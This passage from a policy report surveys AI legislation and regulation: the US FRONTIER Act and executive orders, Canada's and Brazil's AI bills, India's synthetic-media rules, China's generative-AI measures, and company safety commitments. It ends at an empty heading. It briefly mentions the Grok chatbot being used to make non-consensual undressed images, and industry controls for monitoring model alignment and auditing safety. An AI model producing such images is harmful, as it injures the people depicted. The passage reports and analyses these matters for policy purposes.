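Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Republicans can still act during the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Cruz said in September that any markup would have to happen then. A committee vote in December would leave very little time for a Senate floor vote, House passage and the president's signature. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

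New committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing from January. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, so her objections will shape the starting text. In the House, Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. The new chairs will probably want stronger duties and less pre-emption than Republicans offered.

Most bills will still need three-fifths of the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican votes. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and his administration has asked for pre-emption of state laws. Some compromise on pre-emption looks unavoidable, because a bill with none would risk his veto and a bill with a lot would lose Democrats. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, Athena Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal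 standard. The FRONTIER Act is the most likely model, because it is already fully drafted and its sponsors have shown how far pre-emption can be narrowed while keeping Republican support.

### Canada and Brazil

Canada's AI bill died without Parliament voting it down. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with large fines, but it left that term to be defined in later regulations. Critics said Parliament was being asked to approve a law whose scope nobody knew, and that the government had consulted too few people. In late 2023 the minister proposed extensive amendments to fill the gap.

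The House of Commons sent the bill to its industry committee in April 2023. Members started with the privacy clauses, got stuck there and never reached the AI part. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and any unfinished government bills. The Commons can revive such bills by motion in the next session, but an election was called in March before it could sit again. The new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would rethink the law.

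Trudeau's government might have hurried the bill through if it had held a majority. But much of the difficulty came from combining the AI rules with a contentious privacy reform, which meant they could not advance separately. American sponsors have used large bills to get AI clauses past obstacles, whereas in Canada the larger bill held the AI rules back.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 got further. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023 from a draft by a commission of jurists, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses, gives people rights against automated decisions and allows fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. It also entitles authors and artists to payment when developers train on their work, a provision that technology companies strongly opposed. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on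 the bill in 2025. The committee was expected to vote by the end of that year, but the vote was delayed until 2026, an election year.

If Brazil's Chamber of Deputies misses a date for voting on the AI bill, the bill is delayed but does not lapse. Brazil's rules are more favorable to it than Canada's or America's would be. When the current legislature ends on 31 January 2027, the Chamber shelves most unfinished bills but exempts those that came from the Senate, as this one did. If deputies have not voted by then, the new Chamber can continue with the same text. If deputies amend it, the bill goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject their changes before the president decides whether to sign.

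## Rules made by ministries in India and China

India and China have regulated AI mainly through rules that their ministries make under existing statutes. Both governments have also announced broader laws that would cover AI, but neither has passed one.

### How a ministry makes law under an old statute

India's binding AI rules rest on two sections of the Information Technology Act, which Parliament passed in 2000. One of them, Section 79, protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or sends material on another person's behalf, which includes social networks, messaging services and web hosts. The protection, known as safe harbour, lasts only while the intermediary exercises due diligence.

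Section 87 lets the central government make rules to carry out the Act, and the government has used it to define due diligence in increasing detail. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology cited this section for its 2026 rules on AI-generated media, according to a commentary in the legal directory Chambers.

To make a rule, Indian officials draft the text, normally invite comments, and publish the final version in the official Gazette. The government must then lay the rule before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days, and the Houses can amend or annul it. The rule takes effect in the meantime and needs no approving vote to stay in force.

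The ministry released draft rules on AI-generated media in October 2025, and the final rules came into force four months later, on 20 February 2026, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co. India's data protection law, which required an act of Parliament, has taken far longer. A government committee produced the first draft bill in 2018, ministers withdrew a later version in 2022, and Parliament passed the Act in 2023. The government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025, and they take effect in phases until May 2027, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates.

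A ministry can change or cancel a rule as quickly as it made it, by publishing another notice in the Gazette. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, lists amendments to the 2021 rules for intermediaries in October 2022, April 2023, October 2025 and February 2026. Courts can also strike down a rule that goes beyond its parent Act. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down the part of the 2023 amendment that would have let a government unit label online reports about the government's business as fake.

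### The act that never came and the advisory that lasted two weeks

In March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior technology minister, presented plans for a Digital India Act to replace the 2000 statute. In his slides he proposed rules for high-risk AI systems, including a framework for testing their quality, and questioned whether platforms should keep safe harbour. The government never published a draft or introduced a bill. Chandrasekhar lost his race for a seat in the general election of spring 2024 and left the government, and the 2000 statute stayed in place.

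In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini angered ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, the ministry tried a much quicker way to regulate AI by sending platforms an advisory. It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, to label such models as fallible, and to report within 15 days on what they had done.

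The permission requirement had very little legal force. The ministry cited the due diligence duties in its 2021 rules and warned of penalties, but neither those rules nor the Act gave it the power to license AI models, and it had not used section 87 to create that power. The advisory set no criteria for granting permission or procedure for seeking it. Chandrasekhar then said on social media that the requirement applied to large platforms but not start-ups, a distinction missing from the advisory. Some commentators nonetheless treated the advisory as law.

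Companies still had some reason to take the ministry's letter seriously. If a platform ignored it, someone could later argue in court that the platform had failed in its due diligence and so lost safe harbour. An official letter can influence companies in India even when nobody can enforce it directly, especially those that need the government's goodwill for other things.

On 15 March, after protests from investors and AI companies, the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the request for labels. Pattanaik uses the episode to show how easily the ministry can reverse its own rules. It is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the ministry withdrew a letter, not a rule. The gazetted rules have proved easy to amend, but most of the amendments have added duties.

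### Guidelines in place of a law

After the advisory, the ministry spent more than a year on a general policy. It published a report on AI governance and took comments until 27 February 2025, a month later than first planned, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation*. The final AI Governance Guidelines appeared on 5 November 2025. They set out seven principles, make recommendations in six areas, and carry no penalties.

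The ministry said at the time that India did not need a separate AI law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government repeated this to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, on 19 December. It argued that the Information Technology Act, data protection law and the regulators of individual industries could handle most of the risks, so a single law across all sectors was unnecessary "at that stage", in the outlet's paraphrase.

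The argument was reasonable for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The harm occurs when a fake spreads, most fakes spread through platforms, and the Act already gave the ministry power over platforms. The argument applied less well to dangers that arise inside an AI company, such as a model that helps users hack, because the 2000 Act contains no duties for people who train models. Regulators of banks or telecoms companies cannot easily fill that gap either. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) describes draft guidelines on responsible AI use that the telecoms regulator published on 30 October 2026, but they concern telecoms systems.

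### The February 2026 rules on synthetic media

The rules the ministry published on 10 February 2026 are binding. They cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered so that it looks real and depicts a person or event in a way people could mistake for the genuine thing. The definition excludes text, so the rules do not apply to most of what chatbots write. The ministry also excluded routine editing, ordinary documents, and changes that only improve accessibility or clarity. In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, Nanda (2026) considered the October draft far too broad and welcomed these exceptions.

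Companies that offer tools for making synthetic media must use technical measures to stop users from making prohibited kinds, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, false documents, and depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive. They must attach a prominent label and permanent metadata to all other synthetic media, including a unique identifier that links the file to their systems, and may not let anyone remove the label or metadata. The ministry dropped a draft requirement that the label cover a tenth of the image.

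According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India have additional duties. Before a user posts, the platform must ask whether the content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content if it is. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through has failed in its due diligence.

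The ministry cut the deadlines for removing content at the same time:

| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order, or reasoned notice from an authorised official, to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
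| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit covers much more than AI content. Indian authorities can order the removal of anything illegal under any of the country's laws, including those on national security and public order, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, explains that the new rules extend these existing takedown duties to synthetic media. Three months earlier, the ministry had made removal orders harder to issue. An amendment that took effect on 15 November 2025 allowed only senior officials to send removal notices and required them to give reasons, according to the government's Digital India site. The new rules then cut the time platforms have to comply from 36 hours to three.

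Platforms had ten days to comply with the rules. On the day it published them, the ministry also issued explanatory guidance, which is summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published guidance*. Even so, ten days is very little time to build a system that checks uploads before publication.

The February rules pass all four tests for a binding rule. They apply now, they name intermediaries and large platforms, the ministry and the courts can act on breaches, and breaches have consequences. Those consequences are indirect, because the rules set no fine of their own. A platform that fails in its due diligence loses safe harbour and can then be prosecuted or sued over what its users posted.

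The ministry used this threat against an AI product a few weeks before the new rules. In early January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women in photographs. On 2 January the ministry gave X 72 hours to act and warned that it could lose safe harbour. Indian media, citing government sources, later reported that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. The case shows that the ministry can get quick results from a large platform during a scandal. It is weaker evidence about routine duties such as labelling, where there may be no public anger or obvious victim.

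### Whether the old Act can carry the new duties

Nanda's main objection is that the rules may contradict the statute they rest on. Section 79 was designed for companies that act as conduits, and one of its conditions is that the intermediary does not select or modify the information it transmits. A platform that has to screen uploads, judge whether they are deceptive and remove some of them does much of an editor's work. The ministry anticipated this and added a clause saying that a platform does not lose its safe harbour by making such removals. But a delegated rule cannot rewrite its parent Act, and the clause's validity will be uncertain until a court decides.

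The objection is stronger against some duties than others. Section 79 itself requires due diligence and compliance with government guidelines, and it removes protection from a platform that learns of illegal material and leaves it up. A duty to take down content after a court order fits easily with these conditions, but a duty to examine every upload before publication is harder to reconcile with them.

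The same difficulty arises for companies that make AI tools. An image generator produces new content on request, which is hard to describe as storing or passing on someone else's material. If a court held that such a company was not an intermediary, the duties in these rules would not apply to it, and neither would the safe harbour.

Nanda also expects platforms to remove too much. Companies cannot review a large volume of notices by hand in three hours, so they will rely on automated filters, which are poor at recognising satire and perform worse in many Indian languages. Platforms also risk losing their legal protection if they leave up a deepfake, but risk little by wrongly removing a joke. Smaller companies may struggle with the cost. The rules also provide for a platform to disclose an offending user's identity to the victim who complained, and Nanda points out that no judge or official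 checks the disclosure first.

### The turn towards a law

Indian officials began to change their position within months of telling Parliament that no general law was necessary. In April 2026 the government set up an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) cites officials who expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering large language model developers, and to apply it to every company offering AI services in India. In June Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, told the news agency PTI that the existing law long predated modern AI and that a new framework might be necessary.

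The ministry's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, went further on 3 July, saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026). He said that officials could prepare a draft but that he could not comment on when a law would come out. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, linked the change to worries about cyber threats as well as deepfakes.

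On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described it as the foundation of India's future framework. His own words, quoted in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), were less definite than the headline: "I will request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper." This suggests that officials had not yet written the paper, and perhaps had not been formally asked for it. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

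By 23 October, the deadline had already become less definite. At a conference in Delhi, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now justified a law, but he promised the consultation paper only in the "coming weeks", EconoTimes reported. The one-month deadline passed on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid international concern about AI and encryption.

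The explanation is plausible, since a paper on AI safety written in early October could well have looked dated by December. But it would justify a delay at almost any time, because the technology keeps changing. A consultation paper also suits a fast-moving subject, because its purpose is to ask questions, and officials can revise their plans when the answers arrive.

Another promised paper on AI has been delayed longer. An Indian government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said the second would follow in two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not yet prepared it.

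Even if the consultation paper appears soon, India will be at only the second of the eight steps from promise to enforcement. If the law leaves details to delegated rules, as the data protection Act did, the ministry will also have to write those. To have a law that binds AI developers before 2028, India would have to move several times faster than it did on data protection.

### China's missing AI law

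China's central government came closer to committing to a comprehensive AI statute. The State Council, the country's cabinet, publishes an annual list of the laws and regulations it plans to work on. Its 2023 plan included a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, and its 2024 plan listed the bill again. The 2025 plan left out the bill and referred only in general terms to legislative work on the healthy development of AI.

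An item on such a plan is only an intention to legislate. Groups of Chinese legal scholars wrote and circulated their own drafts, but the government never published an official one. It did not explain the omission either. The leadership was still interested in AI rules. In April 2025, only weeks before the State Council released its plan, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should speed up work on AI laws and regulations. The most likely explanation is that a single statute would have forced ministries to settle difficult questions, such as copyright and liability, when the government wanted its AI companies to grow quickly and its regulators could already act without one.

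In October 2025 the Standing Committee of China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. One new article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical standards, and strengthen risk monitoring, but it gives companies no detailed duties. Like Britain, China had no separate AI law and used cyber security legislation that was already under way, though the clause in Britain's bill would give ministers much more specific powers.

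### China's binding measures

Chinese ministries can make rules within their own fields to carry out national laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on AI and usually acts jointly with other ministries. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar media, took effect in January 2023.

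China's regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. It softened several duties after companies and scholars objected, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced prohibited content. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the quality of their data, and drops the three-month deadline. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

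Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. A technical document issued in February 2024 explains how to prepare. The provider compiles at least 2,000 test questions, draws 1,000 of them at random, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%. It also keeps a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The document is formally guidance, but regulators rely on it when they decide whether to accept a filing, so a provider that wants to launch has little choice but to follow it.

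China therefore already requires a test before release, which British and American lawmakers are still arguing about. The test differs from the one safety researchers want because most of the risks in the document concern what a model might say, including political content the government forbids, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A model can pass easily and still be good at writing malware. Because of the exemption, the test also does not cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

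China's labelling measures followed the same pattern more slowly. The regulator published a draft in September 2024 and the final text in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when content is, or probably is, AI-generated. App stores must check whether their apps comply. China's measures cover text, which India's rules do not, and companies had almost six months to prepare, compared with ten days in India.

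The penalties under China's generative AI measures mostly come from other statutes, namely the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where none of these applies, the regulator can issue a warning, order a correction, and suspend the service if the company refuses. The legislature's 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised its heaviest fines to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which strengthened the ministries' AI measures without changing their text.

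The regulator has enforced these rules on a large scale. It had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. Its targets included unregistered services, tools for making deepfakes without consent, and content with missing labels.

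These figures come from the regulator itself, and they count actions rather than the share of offenders caught. Campaigns of this kind also produce bursts of activity that may fade. Even so, the figures are much stronger evidence of enforcement than exists for most AI rules elsewhere. The regulator can stop a company from offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and hundreds of companies have complied with its requirements.

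### The same gap in two systems

The two countries have ended up in a similar position:

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| General law | Digital India Act, announced in 2023 and never introduced; consultation paper on an AI law overdue | AI Law in the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024, absent from the 2025 plan |
| Narrow rules that bind | Synthetic media, since February 2026 | Generative AI services, since August 2023; labelling, since September 2025 |
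| From published draft to application | About four months | About four months for generative AI; almost a year for labelling |
| Who must obey | Online platforms and companies offering tools for synthetic media | Companies offering AI services to the public; platforms; app stores |
| Main penalty | Loss of safe harbour | Fines under other statutes; suspension of the service |

Neither India nor China has an AI law, but ministries in both countries were already imposing binding duties on companies through narrow rules while Congress was still negotiating drafts. Those rules will not necessarily lead to an AI law. India's ministry has gone about as far as an Act on intermediaries allows, and perhaps further. Chinese ministries have more room, because they can draw on several broad statutes and seldom face a court willing to strike down their rules.

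### What speed costs

The best argument for rules made by ministries is that they take effect while the problem still exists. Deepfake tools spread quickly, and the Indian ministry had labelling duties in force four months after its first draft. Errors in such rules are also easier to correct. Officials removed the one-tenth label requirement in India and the three-month retraining deadline in China without having to amend a statute. The Pioneer reported that by July 2026 the Indian ministry was proposing another change, a label that stays visible throughout a video.

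This flexibility leaves companies uncertain about what they will have to do. A platform that redesigned its systems in February may have to do so again if the July proposal goes through, with no parliamentary timetable to show when the change is coming. A rule made by one ministry is also vulnerable to changes in that ministry's priorities. A new minister, or pressure from a foreign government on behalf of its companies, could lead the ministry to end the rule with a notice in the Gazette. Repealing a statute would give those who benefit from it more time to object.

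The lack of a parliamentary vote matters most for rules that restrict speech. India's three-hour limit gives officials considerable influence over what people can read, and no member of parliament had to vote for it. Parliament can annul a rule afterwards, but this is a weak substitute because a government with a majority will rarely allow the vote. The courts have been a stronger check, but a challenge can take years. The Bombay High Court's decision on the fact-checking unit came almost 18 months after the ministry made the rule.

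Ministries also tend not to write rules that constrain their own governments. Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The state of Telangana used the system to check welfare claims and cut off thousands of families, who then had to prove they were poor. No law required an official to review the decision or explain it.

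India's 2026 rules would not have helped the widow, since they regulate platforms and synthetic media. China's generative AI measures have a similar gap, because a government office that uses a model for its own work is not offering a service to the public. Pattanaik concludes that India needs a statute that holds the state to the same standard as business. Parliament could impose such duties on every ministry and state government, with a right of appeal for people like the widow. The technology ministry has no comparable authority over a state's welfare department, and the 2000 Act gives it little basis for claiming any. The delayed consultation paper will give an early sign of how much the promised law would add to India's existing rules, depending on whether it addresses the state's own use of AI.

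## Executive orders and voluntary commitments

A US president can change AI policy quickly by executive order, but these orders seldom impose direct duties on private companies, and the next president can revoke them. Successive administrations have therefore relied on voluntary commitments from the companies, which courts cannot enforce as such.

### How an order reaches a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. A president therefore needs authority from a statute to give AI companies orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from industry for national defence, and export control law lets the Commerce Department decide who may buy sensitive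 American technology abroad.

Presidents can also set conditions on what the government buys. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, and to write that standard into their contracts. Developers don't have to sell to the government, but those that do can lose the contract and have to pay for removing their model if it doesn't meet the standard.

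A new president can revoke an executive order by signing another, without giving reasons. Final rules that agencies made under the order are harder to remove, because they stay in the regulations until the agency repeals them, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. A requirement can therefore last longer if the agency finalized it before the change of president.

### Biden's reporting duty for large models

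President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed officials, and it applied mainly to government, according to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. One passage that affected companies was Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the largest models under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

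Developers had to report what they were training, how they protected it, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. This applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and size.

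The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024. That September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file them. Anyone who wilfully refused a demand under the Defense Production Act of 1950 risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The companies that received the survey were therefore legally required to answer it, but the department did not publish their names or answers, so outsiders could not judge how well the requirement worked.

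The department never finalized the proposed rule. In July 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule every task due within 270 days of the order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo anything they had done under it that conflicted with his own policy.

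A final rule would have lasted longer, but probably not much, because the new officials could have stopped sending out the surveys. The order's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations has outlasted its duties. Lawmakers reused it in state laws on frontier models and in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026.

### The chip rule that officials dropped without repealing

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. Unlike the reporting proposal, this rule was final. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May.

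The Commerce Department had sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out. The department capped how much computing power most other countries could import. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful models, unless their developers had published them. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, objected strongly, as did several governments in the middle group.

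On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. It promised to publish a formal repeal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and a replacement rule later. By the end of 2025, it had published neither.

A government can therefore announce a repeal and fail to enact it, just as it can with a rule. The department could have repealed the rule quickly, since export controls are exempt from most of the usual rulemaking steps. But it had little reason to hurry, because telling its staff not to enforce the rule had the same practical effect. The remaining text posed a small risk to companies, because a later administration could in theory pursue old breaches. A company could reply that the department had publicly said it would not enforce the rule. A press release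 does not change a regulation, so readers can check whether such a rule still exists by looking for the repeal in the Federal Register.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

An executive order cannot override state law, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025 gave tasks to federal agencies. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, and states on the list would lose access to leftover money from a $42 billion broadband programme. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the communications regulator was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

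The Justice Department created its task force in January. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list, which also delayed the broadband penalty and the disclosure standard that depended on it. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's AI law. The order gave Colorado a powerful new opponent in court but created no new law, so judges still had to decide the case under the Constitution and existing statutes.

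State legislators mostly kept regulating AI. In June 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to. The order may have discouraged some bills in states that needed the broadband money, but it is hard to count bills that legislators decided not to write.

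### A federal review with secret terms

By the spring of 2026 Trump was considering some federal oversight of frontier models. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May over his concerns about the policy, then signed an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June. His officials negotiated a voluntary framework, whereas Biden had demanded reports under a statute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met the officials at the White House in early August and agreed to let the government review frontier models.

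Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public could not read the terms. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, urged Trump to publish the terms and objected to a confidential process giving the government priority access to frontier models. There may be good reasons to keep test results secret, since they could help hackers or rivals, but those reasons do not apply to the list of what companies agreed to do. While that list is secret, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

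### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about the accord at a state dinner in the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

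The six signatories agreed that companies should have four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

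The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on five with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
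| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to hold a meeting" at which independent board members check whether the company is complying | Whether the meeting has to happen at all |

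A company could meet every deadline while doing very little safety work. It could hire a friendly auditor on 30 December, publish a roadmap that runs to 2030 and adopt standards it already meets. A serious company could use the same five steps to build a real system of checks. The roadmap is the only step that has to be made public, so outsiders may struggle to tell the two companies apart.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It can ask the companies for evidence and embarrass them, but the accord gives it no right to inspect anything. The outside auditors are therefore the main check, and Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that they are also the main weakness. The companies have not defined who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might judge controls it helped design, or agree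 to a scope too narrow to cover the serious risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict rules on who may do them, but the gap is real and dates back to the first commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. O'Brien and Miller pointed out then that some of these involved third-party oversight without any detail on who would do the auditing.

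### The Paris Call and other promises by states

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

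The promise to share alerts is a useful addition because a hidden flaw in one company's model may also affect others. The promise of testing adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already agreed to outside audits in the White House accord. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each signatory decide when testing is necessary. Without a deadline or an agreed limit, even a well-funded monitor would have trouble proving a breach.

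International declarations on AI have become less focused on safety since 2023. The first summit, in Britain that year, produced the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety and fair access. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 put more weight on "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reported. At the same summit the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Declarations like these impose no duties on companies. The governments that sign them promise at most to regulate or co-operate later, which puts them at the first of the eight steps.

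### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence comes from eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated media, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

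*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the White House text. For each of the 16 companies, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool for public documents dated no later than the end of 2024. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

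The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five met only about half of the three indicators, which cover cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. These low scores are worrying because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

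The scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies never promised to publish evidence, except for public reporting. A company may also have good reasons not to reveal its defences to potential attackers, so the 17% could understate how well companies guard their weights. Some companies on the list mostly use other firms' models, so the promise hardly applied to them. Apple signed only five months before the search ended.

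The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for dangers before July 2023 and would probably have continued without the promises. Early signatories may have scored higher because companies that already cared about safety signed first. To separate the effect of the promises from that existing concern, a researcher would need to know what each company was doing before it signed and what similar companies did without signing.

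Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, describing what they did about each one. None of the five dated steps under the accord requires such a report.

Later promises have had mixed results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of the leading developers did. xAI published only a draft, promised a final version within three months and missed that deadline too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied.

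Anthropic has had the most difficulty keeping a promise in its safety policy to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would mainly help less careful rivals. The argument may well be right, but it would justify abandoning almost any burdensome safety promise that competitors have not made. Companies mostly keep their promises to publish documents, if sometimes late, and those are much easier to keep than a promise to stop training, which can lose a company its place among the leading developers.

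### How a promise without penalties can still bind

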